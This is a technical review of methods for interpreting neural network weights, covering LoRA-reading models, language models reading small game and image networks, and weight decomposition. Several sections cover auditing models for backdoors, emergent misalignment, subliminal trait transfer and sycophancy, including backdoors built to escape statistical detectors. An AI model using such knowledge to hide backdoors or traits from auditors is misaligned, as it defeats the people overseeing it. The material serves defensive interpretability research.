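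LoRAcles recover topics better than details. The Qwen3-Coder version may describe the right event but attach the wrong name to it, and according to its model card, its answers should not be used to extract exact facts. Keeping only 16 pieces of each kind loses some detail, as does separating what a layer reads from what it writes, but no published test has isolated the cause. According to *LoRAcles*, the readers currently describe only the most prominent changes. ceselder found that every reader of this type failed to detect one model with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on financial advice had led to bad behaviour in general. Activation Oracles helped an agent identify the topic of similar models, so the information may be easier to obtain from activations in this case.

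Weight differences from full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, are harder to read than LoRA adapters. Suppose a full weight difference has 100 pieces of equal strength. The 16 that a LoRAcle keeps would account for only 16% of its squared size, whereas they would capture a rank-16 adapter completely. Real strengths are rarely equal, so the loss is usually smaller. *LoRAcles* reports that its readers can describe some of the behaviours learned in full fine-tuning. Diff Interpretation Tuning discards no pieces, because it runs the whole fine-tuned model. After training only on rank-1 adapters, it still worked well on fully fine-tuned versions of Gemma3-4B, but noticeably less well on those of Qwen3-4B. This gap suggests that the method's adapter relies on more than low rank.

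Even when the base model and format are fixed, a reader may perform poorly on new kinds of fine-tuning. In *LoL LoRAcle v1*, ceselder applied a reader for Qwen3-14B to adapters for 1,170 language tasks. Its loss on the answers fell from 4.09 to 1.32 after further training on 1,130 of the adapters. Part of this drop probably came from learning the new style of answer, but sharing a base model clearly doesn't make one reader suitable for every kind of fine-tuning.

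### Changing the base model

The Qwen3-Coder card says its tokens have meaning only in that base model and will not transfer to another, as we would expect from the two-token example.

Developers can repeat the procedure for another base model, but they have to train new adapters and a new reader, and may need to adjust the injection strength. In *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, ceselder found that a reader for Olmo-3.1-32B could not distinguish one adapter's tokens from another's at the usual strength. Olmo normalises its activations after each block, not before, so its attention layers receive the residual stream at its raw size. Doubling the injected vectors produced a gap of 0.544 between the right and wrong tokens (1.926 against 2.470). The reader then correctly identified subjects such as stone-crushing machinery, though it again tended to get names wrong.

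Subliminal learning gives independent evidence that a weight change depends on its starting point. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on them. A student that started from the same model as the teacher came to name owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. Students that started from a different model generally did not pick up the trait.

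A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + εΔ the teacher's, with ε small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about εJΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student at θ that takes a small step of size η to reduce half the squared difference moves by

ηεJᵀJΔ

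The dot product of this step with the teacher's change Δ is ηε‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So whatever the inputs are, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves partly towards it. A student with other starting weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, so this guarantee doesn't hold. The calculation also covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many. Later experiments found the effect in additional open models, but also found that it depends on the adapter's rank and may vanish if the test prompt lacks the system prompt from training.

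An auditor who looked only at the lists of numbers would have no reason to suspect anything. *LoRAcles* reports that its readers can detect changes like the student's from the weights. They can do this because the student's change is expressed in the coordinates of a base model they already work with.

Instead of training a new reader, one could in principle translate a weight difference with a map M from the first model's residual stream to the second's. A direction u that a layer writes becomes Mu, and a direction v that it reads becomes M⁻ᵀv. If M is a rotation, u and v turn in the same way. If M doubles the first coordinate, a written (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) while a read (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0). A LoRAcle's tokens would therefore need two translations, one for written directions and one for read directions. ceselder's model cards report no attempt at this.

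Translation works between exact copies of a model. Sweeney's film-review adapter recovered almost all its accuracy once its coordinates matched those of the relabelled base model. In 2025, Rinaldi and colleagues tried the harder task of moving weight differences between transformers with different pretraining, first matching their attention heads and hidden units without using any data. The transferred changes could improve the new model on the original task, but the gains were modest compared with direct fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues had more success that year when they added the weight difference from one release of Llama to the next without any matching. In their controlled experiments, this worked best when the two base models were linearly connected, as models with a shared training history often are.

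## Reading the whole weights of unrelated networks

Methods that interpret weight differences rely on the base model for most of what those differences mean. Kabra and colleagues tried to interpret weights without a base model. Their Weight Oracle takes the raw weights of small transformers, each from a separate training run.

### A reader trained on tiny transformers

The reader is Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Each target has one layer, a residual stream of 8 numbers, two attention heads and 16 hidden units, for a total of about 2,000 weights. This total leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors, which is not in the reader's input. Each target takes in four tokens and outputs one of ten classes, based on its own random assignment of tokens to classes.

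The reader takes in the weight matrices row by row. For a row r of 8 or 16 numbers from matrix m, it receives the token

Pr + τₘ

where P is a learned matrix that stretches the row to 2,048 numbers, the width of the reader's own vectors, and τₘ is a learned label for the matrix. The labels turned out to be essential. Without them, the reader could not tell the weights from the vector it had to multiply them by, and it never learned even a single multiplication.

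Kabra and colleagues first trained the reader to simulate its targets, that is, to predict a target's output from the target's weights and an input. They generated new matrices as well as new targets throughout. When the task was to multiply one matrix by one vector, the reader's accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%.

The next task was a whole feed-forward block in one pass through the reader:

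h′ = h + W₂ GELU(W₁h)

The reader's accuracy rose to 45% and stayed there because it had learned to predict the class from h instead of learning to use W₁ and W₂. The reader received h as part of its input, and h was also the first term of the sum that determined the class. A classifier that used h and ignored the weights was right 45.1% of the time. For example, suppose the class is the position of the larger entry in the result and h is (3, 1). If the block adds (0, 1), the result is (3, 2), and h alone gives the right class. If it adds (0, 4), the result is (3, 5), and h alone gives the wrong one.

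The researchers then split up the computation. The reader did only multiplications, in five separate passes, and ordinary code did the steps in between, such as normalising, applying GELU and adding the result to h. Accuracy on new targets reached 99.0%. The code supplied the algorithm, and it could have done the multiplications too, exactly and with far less compute. The aim was to find out whether a language model can use weights at all when it receives them as tokens. It can, but it did not learn to chain the steps together in a single pass.

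### Detecting hidden faults

To audit models, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to answer 17 fixed questions about a target model, such as whether it has dead neurons or how large its attention weights are. Some of the roughly 4,400 training targets had harmless faults, such as added noise or disabled neurons, but none had a backdoor. In the test, the reader answered 13 of the questions for each of 50 clean models and 50 models with backdoors, and the researchers combined each model's answers into one anomaly score.

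They measured success by AUROC, this time on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. If two clean models score 1 and 3, and two backdoored models score 2 and 4, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The reader scored 0.93 on one standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds, some of them faint or designed to escape statistical detectors. Within the mixture, a simple statistic of the attention weights did slightly better than the reader on the standard kind (0.93 against 0.89), but it scored only 0.45 on the faintest kind, where the reader scored 0.77. The reader's advantage is that it never fails completely on any kind. False alarms remain a serious problem, because the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors also flagged 20% of clean models. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor,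 about 21 of every 22 alarms would be false.

The reader's questions hardly depend on the differences between the models' internal codes, so these results don't show that it overcame them. A dead neuron is a row of zeros wherever it is in the list, and rotating the residual stream does not change the overall size of a matrix. The ability to simulate a target did not help much. A reader that started from the trained simulator scored 0.73 on the mixture, against 0.81 for one that started fresh. Kabra and colleagues accept that the reader detects statistical traces of backdoors, not the mechanism itself.

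All the targets also share one tiny architecture, so a given label always refers to a matrix with the same shape and role. Larger targets would need many more tokens, and Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to require too much compute beyond a few million parameters unless someone can compress the weights.

### General models and game-playing networks

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write small networks with no special training for the task. In the best-known demonstration, Astra received 17,253 weights as text, with no tools, and identified the game the network played as Breakout with 99% confidence. It correctly named all four games in the test.

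*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) covers very different set-ups, sorted by what Astra could use. Astra worked from the raw numbers alone only in the experiments on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it could write Python programs, and in some it could also run the model.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game test within days. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they found that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 runs. When they shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models fell to chance, so the models must have been using the numbers. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, was right a little under 40% of the time, still well above its score on shuffled weights.

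The input to these networks explains much of the success. The board has 10 × 10 squares and five channels, and the prompt gives the role of each channel, such as the player's piece, moving objects or rewards. Each square in each channel connects to 32 hidden units, which makes

10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000

weights, or 93% of the file. Training turns these weights into a map. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the error signal at the hidden unit times the input value. If no object of a given kind ever appears on a square, that input is always 0, the gradient is always 0, and the weight keeps its small starting value. Squares that matter end up with larger weights.

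Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, drew these maps with three lines of Python. The paddle in Breakout shows up as a row along the bottom, and the maze in Pac-Man is plainly visible. Astra had to find such patterns without a plotting program, but it seems to be good at this. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave it a picture's raw colour values as a list of numbers, without the width or height, and it correctly guessed that the picture showed the jack of spades.

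A large file can therefore be easy to read if most of it is a picture, but size matters more for other files. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

### Three new games

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In the first, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. In the second, Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. In the third, a shooting game, the player stays on the middle row and fires with "up" and "down".

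Astra recovered the layouts in every run. It found the nine mole holes and named Whac-A-Mole all three times. An earlier network with less training used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

Astra mostly missed how the games worked. It thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it, and it never noticed that the spaceship fires the bullets. It called the asteroid game Frogger all three times. The one exception was a run on the shooting game, where it reasoned that if the player never leaves the middle row but the weights for "up" and "down" are strong, those actions must do something other than move. It correctly concluded that they fire at targets above and below.

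The layout is in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square. To find out what an action does, the reader has to follow the computation through two hidden layers. Even then, some facts may be missing, such as where bullets come from, because the network only has to learn where they are dangerous.

### Meaning fixed outside the network

The first input of a game network stands for the same square in every training run, because the game's designers decided this and training cannot change it. The same is true of the pixels that enter an image classifier, the tokens that enter a language model, and the numbered classes or actions that come out. Inputs and outputs therefore have the same meaning across unrelated networks, at least if the networks use the same input and output format. But the meaning of hidden unit 12 depends entirely on how each network's training run happened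 to go.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, ran a test that separates the anchor from the weights. The networks played four Atari games, taking as input the console's memory, which is 128 numbers with no spatial arrangement. Opus 5.5 could see which memory addresses had large weights in all four networks. To name the game, it also had to know what those addresses hold, which people have published for some games. It recalled, for example, where Breakout stores the ball's position. It named the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts, including all five for Pong. It was also right all five times for Freeway, mainly because the output weights strongly favoured upward moves. It failed all five times for Ms. Pac-Man, where it found the addresses that stood out but remembered no list that fitted them.

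Kundu also reordered the hidden units of each network, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. Opus 5.5 still named the game in 6 of 8 attempts. A trained reader may learn rules that hold only for one order of units, as in the earlier two-unit example. A general model has not learned such rules, and here Opus 5.5 relied mostly on the input and output weights anyway.

Familiar input and output formats can also mislead a reader. In another of Kundu's tests, networks for four simple control tasks all had 8 inputs and 4 actions, with unused ones added where necessary. This happens to be the normal format of the LunarLander task. Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, although that was right for only one network in four. It identified evidence against this answer but gave reasons to discount it.

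### Vehicles and animals in the wrong order

The clearest case comes from an audit of Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. In the usual numbering of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 are animals. The output layer has a row of weights for each class, and the weights from many hidden units have one sign in the vehicle rows and the opposite sign in the animal rows. A reader can find this split by comparing the signs, without knowing what any of the hidden units detect.

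In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Opus 5.5 received the weights as text, with no tools and no class names. It found the split and named the dataset. It then received the same network with the outputs renumbered, which moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 but did not change the network's accuracy on photographs.

| Output | Class in the usual numbering | Class in the renumbered network |
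|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bird | Airplane |
| 4 | Deer | Automobile |
| 5 | Dog | Ship |
| 7 | Horse | Truck |

Opus 5.5 found the group again, at its new positions. But it concluded that the groups matched the usual class numbering, and all nine pairs of classes it then interpreted were wrong. It described outputs 4, 5 and 7 (automobile, ship and truck) as four-legged animals. It had found the relations between rows in the weights, but had taken the class names from its memory of CIFAR-10.

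To get the names right, a reader would have to work from the pixels through the middle layers until it found that output 4 responds to, say, wheels. Opus 5.5 reported reading the first and last layers closely but only sampling the ones between. Following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. The renumbering test was also run only once, so it doesn't establish the limit of what the model could do.

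In a second example from the audit, Opus 5.5 mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. Opus 5.5 found a "dark green" feature and correctly linked it to output 4, but called that output "frog". The feature responded most strongly to trees. Opus 5.5 got the colour right because colours are anchored at the input, but the colour alone was not enough to identify the object.

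Tools help less here than expected. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, let Astra write programs and run the target network up to 50 times. One task was to name the shuffled outputs of a classifier for 12 pet breeds. When given three of the names or none, Astra passed 2 of 12 attempts. It matched breeds to outputs by how similar their weights were, so it could fail by swapping just two breeds that look alike.

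### What can be read in the middle of a network

Some facts about hidden layers can be established without knowing what each direction represents. An important example is the copying head, an attention head that helps a transformer continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head attends to the token after the first "A" and makes "B" more likely. It does this for any A and B, so one can recognise it without knowing which direction stands for which token.

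Suppose a head's value and output matrices multiply to a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The head writes a vector in roughly the same direction as the one it reads, which is what copying requires. Rotating the residual stream by 45 degrees changes the rows to (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix scales vectors whose direction it doesn't change, are still 2 and 1. A reader that computes eigenvalues will therefore classify both matrices as copying.

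Kundu trained three small transformers to predict text one character at a time, on Python code, on Japanese in Roman letters and on English. Opus 5.5 received only the middle layers, without the input and output layers that would have shown which character was which. It could analyse the matrices in Python but could not run the network. It looked for heads that copy by multiplying each head's matrices and examining the eigenvalues. In all 15 runs, its list included the head that actually did the copying, though for two of the models it also listed some weaker ones. When asked for the training language, it answered "English" all 15 times.

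Astra had done better on the language question in the MIT report, answering correctly six times out of six on similar models. Middle layers may therefore carry some trace of the language. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Astra was choosing among three candidates and gave confidences of only 0.48 to 0.62. Kundu's version had no list of candidates. Maier considers the copying heads the stronger result, because one can check them against measurements.

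Results for a sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with whatever the user says, may also depend on an anchor. From weights alone, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell which of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic. Opus 5.5 succeeded in all six attempts on Kundu's own pairs when given the vocabulary and the table of token vectors. That table lets a reader check which words a change in the weights would favour. But the two studies used different models to read different fine-tunes, so the table may not explain the difference in results.

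### Auditing small language models

Goworek and colleagues ran a test closer to a real audit. They gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each and told it that one of them had learned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could read the weight files but not run any code.

When the bad examples were spread throughout training, Astra identified the right model in all 10 runs. Its evidence came from the input table, where training had clearly changed the vectors of a few very rare tokens in one model but not the other. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they more likely came from the gibberish, which used the entire vocabulary. The input table showed which tokens had been involved, but not what the model did with them.

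When the bad examples appeared only in a short extra training period at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck. It usually pointed to the output weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

The researchers also tested LoRA adapters. Astra could often distinguish adapters with a malicious personality from harmless ones (23 of 32 cases), but it could not distinguish adapters with a backdoor from harmless ones (30 of 64). It did not find the trigger or describe the bad behaviour in any of these tests. LoRAcles sometimes describe such behaviours, but they were trained on thousands of labelled changes to one base model.

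### Networks that a model wrote by hand

Goworek and colleagues also tested a different kind of network, a Breakout player whose weights Astra had written directly, in one reply, without any training. They gave the network to Astra and Opus 5.5 in separate sessions and asked each to translate it into Python. They let both models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

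The two translations also described the network's workings the same way. Two hidden units detect the ball's direction, four others compute the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. The models could produce matching programs even without being told anything about the game, and they inferred that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid.

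This was possible because Astra had designed the network as a program. A designer who wants a unit to hold the ball's column can simply set the weight from each square to that square's column number, so one short rule describes a hundred weights. If b is the ball's column and p the paddle's, the next unit might be

h = max(0, 200(b − p))

With the paddle in column 4, h is 600 when the ball is in column 7 and 0 when the ball is in column 4 or further left. The unit acts as a switch for "the ball is to the right". Once a reader works this out, it can replace the unit with an if-statement and ignore the weights.

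| | Network written by Astra | Network trained by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights that are not zero | 4% | Nearly all |
| Typical size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

Nothing in training favors switches like this. Training adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error, so a unit can end up with hundreds of weak connections and take part in several computations. No single weight in such a unit matters much, and no short rule describes what the unit does. The written network uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units, whereas a trained one can spread the same information over all of them.

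A perfect translation of a written network is therefore weak evidence about trained ones. The two tests also gave the readers different tools, since Astra read the trained game networks without any code. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark is a fairer comparison because Astra worked under the same rules throughout. Astra passed all 478 attempts on networks whose weights came from a program, and 241 of its 243 failures were on trained weights.

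Some of the constructed networks were hard to read. One had six counters, each repeating after a different number of steps, and a generator had shuffled and rescaled its units to hide the design. Astra had to say when the network's outputs would repeat, which could take more than 10 trillion steps. It read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods with the Chinese remainder theorem. It solved all 20 cases without running the network, despite the shuffling and rescaling, because it could look for relations between weights that neither operation changes.

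Trained weights were hard mainly when the answer depended on how the network behaved on photographs that Astra could not see. Astra failed on 31% of those attempts, compared with 6% of the attempts with trained weights where the answer did not depend on unseen data. In one task, it had to merge pairs of similar breeds into single classes without seeing any photographs. It averaged the two rows of output weights, which failed on all ten networks. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position would have passed on eight. Astra found this rule after the researchers mentioned that the features entering the last layer are never negative, a fact about the activations that it had not checked.

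### Scrambled coordinates and newer models

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) scrambles the coordinates of its networks so that the model being tested can't rely on remembering where something sits in a public weight file. It reorders the hidden units and, where the architecture allows it, rotates the internal vectors. Its 42 tasks cover reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks, and recognising requests that no edit could satisfy. The ten reading tasks include naming what a small network was trained to do, finding copying heads in a transformer without its input and output layers, and identifying the concept that fine-tuning added. Models may analyse the weights with code but may not run the network.

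GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 on the reading tasks, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74, and DeepSeek v4-flash averaged 0.47. Each model had only one or two tries per task, and a run counted as zero if the automatic audit flagged it as possible cheating. There is no score for unscrambled versions of the networks, so we don't know how much scrambling lowers the scores. But since Sol averaged 0.93, scrambling can't be a great obstacle for a reader that can write its own analysis.

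The Claude models did much worse when they had to judge whether a language model lacked a skill or had it but could not use it. They scored about 0.49, which is no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. A missing skill leaves no distinctive pattern at the network's input or output, and recognising one would require understanding what the middle of the network can compute.

These limits are changing quickly. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested eight models on a set of 30 attempts on which GPT-6 Astra had done especially badly. GPT-6 Astra had passed 13 of them, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29. On the 15 that depended on unseen photographs, the number passed rose from 1 to 14. The networks in that benchmark are small by design, so the improvement is in choosing and checking a method, and it doesn't show how well the newer model would do on a network with billions of weights.

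## Obstacles that a shared code would not remove

If every language model used the same directions for the same concepts and listed its hidden units in the same order, whatever researchers learned from one model's weights would apply to the next. Researchers who study a single model already have this advantage, because one model has only one code, and they still find its weights hard to interpret. A shared code would not reduce the number of weights, give researchers models with known contents to learn from, or show which connections serve a purpose.

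### Fitting a model into a reader

Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights and can take in 131,072 tokens at once. At one weight per token, its context would hold

131,072 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0016%

of its own weights. The iter.ca note that proposed weight oracles considers packing many weights into each token, much as an Activation Oracle takes in a whole activation as one token. A token's vector has 4,096 entries, so the context would then hold 131,072 × 4,096 ≈ 537 million weights, or 6.7%. Reading the whole model would still take about fifteen full contexts.

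Weights written out as text take up far more room. Kundu measured 2.6 to 4.6 tokens per weight for a small game network, depending on the number format. At 2.6 tokens per weight, 131,072 tokens would hold about 50,000 weights, and Llama's weights would take about 21 billion tokens.

Packing may also produce vectors that the reader cannot use. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys only about 17 bits, and the model can use the rest of the vector's capacity for its own processing. A vector packed with 4,096 weights at 16 bits each would start with 65,536 bits. Attention also selects whole tokens, so the reader could not easily single out one of the 4,096 weights. The note suggests that the reader could learn its own way of encoding weights, but doesn't work out a design.

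Compression would save space but lose information. Rounding each weight to 4 bits would let four weights fit in one 16-bit number, which would raise the share from 6.7% to 27% but make every weight less exact. Another option is to keep only the strongest components of each matrix's singular value decomposition. Each component of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 8,192 numbers, so cutting the matrix to 6.7% of its size would leave 137 of its 4,096 components.

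The strongest pieces may not be the ones an auditor needs. Kabra and colleagues trained their faintest backdoors with a fiftieth of the usual emphasis on the hidden behaviour, and the trigger still typically worked 40% to 90% of the time. They suggest that compression might preserve the traces that matter for safety, but say this is unverified.

A reader that can write programs can analyse weights without holding them all in its context, provided it knows what to compute. In Kundu's experiments, Opus 5.5 used a Python session to analyse both transformers with 7 million weights and fine-tuned models with 100 million trainable weights. As text, the larger models would have taken over 260 million tokens.

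Readers that take in weights directly have so far needed to be much larger than their targets. Atkinson's reader had about 1,000 times as many weights as the part of the classifier it read. Kabra and colleagues' reader had over a million times as many weights as its targets, but still could not combine several steps in one pass.

### Where labelled models come from

Activation readers, such as the one from Karvonen and colleagues, have an almost unlimited supply of training examples from ordinary text. A weight reader needs a whole trained network for each example, along with a correct account of what that network does. Atkinson points out that anyone who already had such accounts would not need the reader.

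Learning to answer even a very simple question about weights can require many networks. Atkinson trained networks of 5,000 weights to accept either any string of a's or only strings with an even number of them, then trained a reader to tell which rule a network had learned. The reader's error was 0.72 after 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000.

One solution is to write the program first and build the network from it. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. For example, a program might compute the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" as 1 and every other token as 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. On "x a x c", it gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The compiled network does the averaging with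 an attention head.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled about 533,000 random programs into transformers and trained a model to recover each program from the weights. These transformers come close to having a shared code, since one compiler built them all by the same rules. On 1,000 new networks, the model reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of the programs it produced behaved like the originals. The 73% may overstate how well the method works, because about 60% of the programs in a sample behaved the same as at least one other program, which suggests that many of them compute common, simple functions.

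Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most compiled weights are zero and that each feature has its own space. Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, tested readers on increasingly realistic networks. "Compressed" networks keep the compiled layers but squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions. "Natural" networks start from random weights and learn to reproduce the output of every block of a compiled network.

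| Networks | Number in the collection | Program tokens predicted correctly | Programs with at least 70% of tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 900,000 | 73% | 60% |
| Compressed | 150,000, plus near-copies | 66% | 38% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60% | 8% |

Baker's readers almost never got a whole program right, even for compiled networks. They predicted all the tokens at once, whereas Thurnherr and Riesen's model predicted them one at a time and could use earlier tokens to predict later ones. Accuracy fell as the networks became more realistic, but the collections also became smaller, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop was due to realism. An ordinary network would probably be harder still, because it doesn't imitate a compiled network block by block.

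Gupta and colleagues train more realistic networks whose mechanism is known. They run both a program and a network on two inputs, and in each they copy an intermediate value from one run into the other. Training rewards the network for changing its output in the same way as the program. They also swap values in parts of the network that should play no role, and penalise any effect on the output. The resulting weights look much more like ordinary trained weights. But there are only 86 of these networks, and each usually took 1 to 8 hours to train on one GPU. Even at one hour each, training as many as Thurnherr and Riesen compiled would take about 60 years on a single GPU.

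The iter.ca note proposes training networks to follow randomly generated flow charts and teaching the reader to recover the charts. The networks could be trained in the ordinary way, but each chart would describe only its network's behaviour, which the network might produce through quite different steps from those in the chart.

A trained network may not implement any short program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as very large programs and deleted the parts that did not affect the output. They often recovered short programs from transformers that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. The method failed on transformers that did not work on longer inputs, perhaps because their mechanisms were more entangled. If a network implements no short program, a reader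 trained to output short programs would have no correct answer for it.

*LoRAcles* uses adapters that were each fine-tuned on known documents. These are the closest to ordinary models, because the base model is an ordinary language model and the training is standard. However, their labels cover only what fine-tuning added, not the knowledge already in the base model. The labels also record what each adapter was trained on, which may differ from what it learned.

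### Interference weights

A model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Researchers call this *superposition*. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a layer should pass each feature on unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. But if the layer reads and writes along these directions, the connection between two features is the dot product of their directions, which is 1 for a feature with itself and about −0.5 for any two different features.

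When only the first feature is active, the layer computes (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), the correct output. When the first two are active, the layer computes (0.5, 0.5, −1), and ReLU turns this into (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both features come out at half strength. The connections of −0.5 are *interference weights*, the same kind of by-product as the link from "IN" to "utions" in the tiny transformer.

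Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model. Deleting small weights would not remove them all, because in a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many interference weights were as large as useful ones. Under one definition, a weight is real if deleting it noticeably raises the model's loss. Testing every weight this way would be impractical for a large model, since 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections.

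A weight's usefulness also depends on the data. In the example above, the squared error is 0.5 whenever the first two features are active together. With the same weights, this adds 0.0005 to the average loss if it happens on one input in 1,000, and 0.25 if it happens on half of all inputs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can help when features tend to occur together, because each can strengthen the other. A reader that receives only a weight file would have to infer how often features occur together from the weights or know it already.

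Several less demanding tests therefore use activations. One correction to the weights strengthens connections between features that are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the corrected weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the dataset. This undermines a main reason for reading weights, which is that they cover inputs nobody has tried. If a backdoor connects features that are never active together in the test data, such a correction could wrongly treat the connection as interference.

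*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked the 16,384 connections in a version of the 128-feature network by importance. Deleting the lowest-ranked ones left a network with lower loss than the original. The evaluation relied on test data, so it does not show that one could separate useful connections from harmful ones using the weights alone.

Comparing separately trained models could help distinguish useful connections from interference. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different seeds, the useful connections were similar in both, while the interference was largely unrelated. One could therefore match the features across models and look for connections that recur. This method would stop working if all models used exactly the same directions, because their features would overlap in the same ways and the interference would recur too.

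### Taking apart the weights of one model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, leaving out only the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They wrote each of the remaining 24 matrices as a sum of simple pieces uvᵀ. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, the directions need not be perpendicular and there can be more pieces than dimensions.

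Their method looks for a set of pieces where each input needs only a few, and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. Testing combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other. If one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the score. During training, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

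The finished decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. Many were easy to describe, such as one that responded to forms of "to be" and another that responded to the word "it". In further runs, making eight times as many pieces available left the number in use almost unchanged, which suggests that this number depends mainly on the model and not on the method's settings.

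The decomposition is still incomplete. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed or weakened the pieces that the method classified as unnecessary, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02, depending on how they did it. The original model had losses in that range between 8% and 27% of the way through pretraining. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

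Even within one model, the method depends on activations as well as weights. It must run the model on text to identify which pieces matter, and its "static" measure of how strongly two attention pieces interact also needs some data. A piece uvᵀ is the same matrix as (−u)(−v)ᵀ, so whether the interaction raises or lowers an attention score depends on which way the activations usually point along v.

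*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that weights alone do not determine the right way to decompose a matrix, so its method ties each piece of the decomposition to a feature found in the activations. In one test, a language model saw four examples that activated the same piece and one that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with this method and 20% with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than chance. The paper also decomposes a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, but decomposing one matrix is much easier than explaining how all the matrices in a model work together.

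It is also unclear whether these methods separate useful connections from interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have not tested this kind of decomposition on a network where the interference is known. Olah and colleagues question the assumption that a model's mechanisms add up to its weights. Suppose two features lie in opposite directions along one axis and the model has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, but two separate doubling mechanisms would add up to a weight of 4. One could treat the shared weight as a single mechanism, but it is less clear how to divide the weights when features share only some of them.
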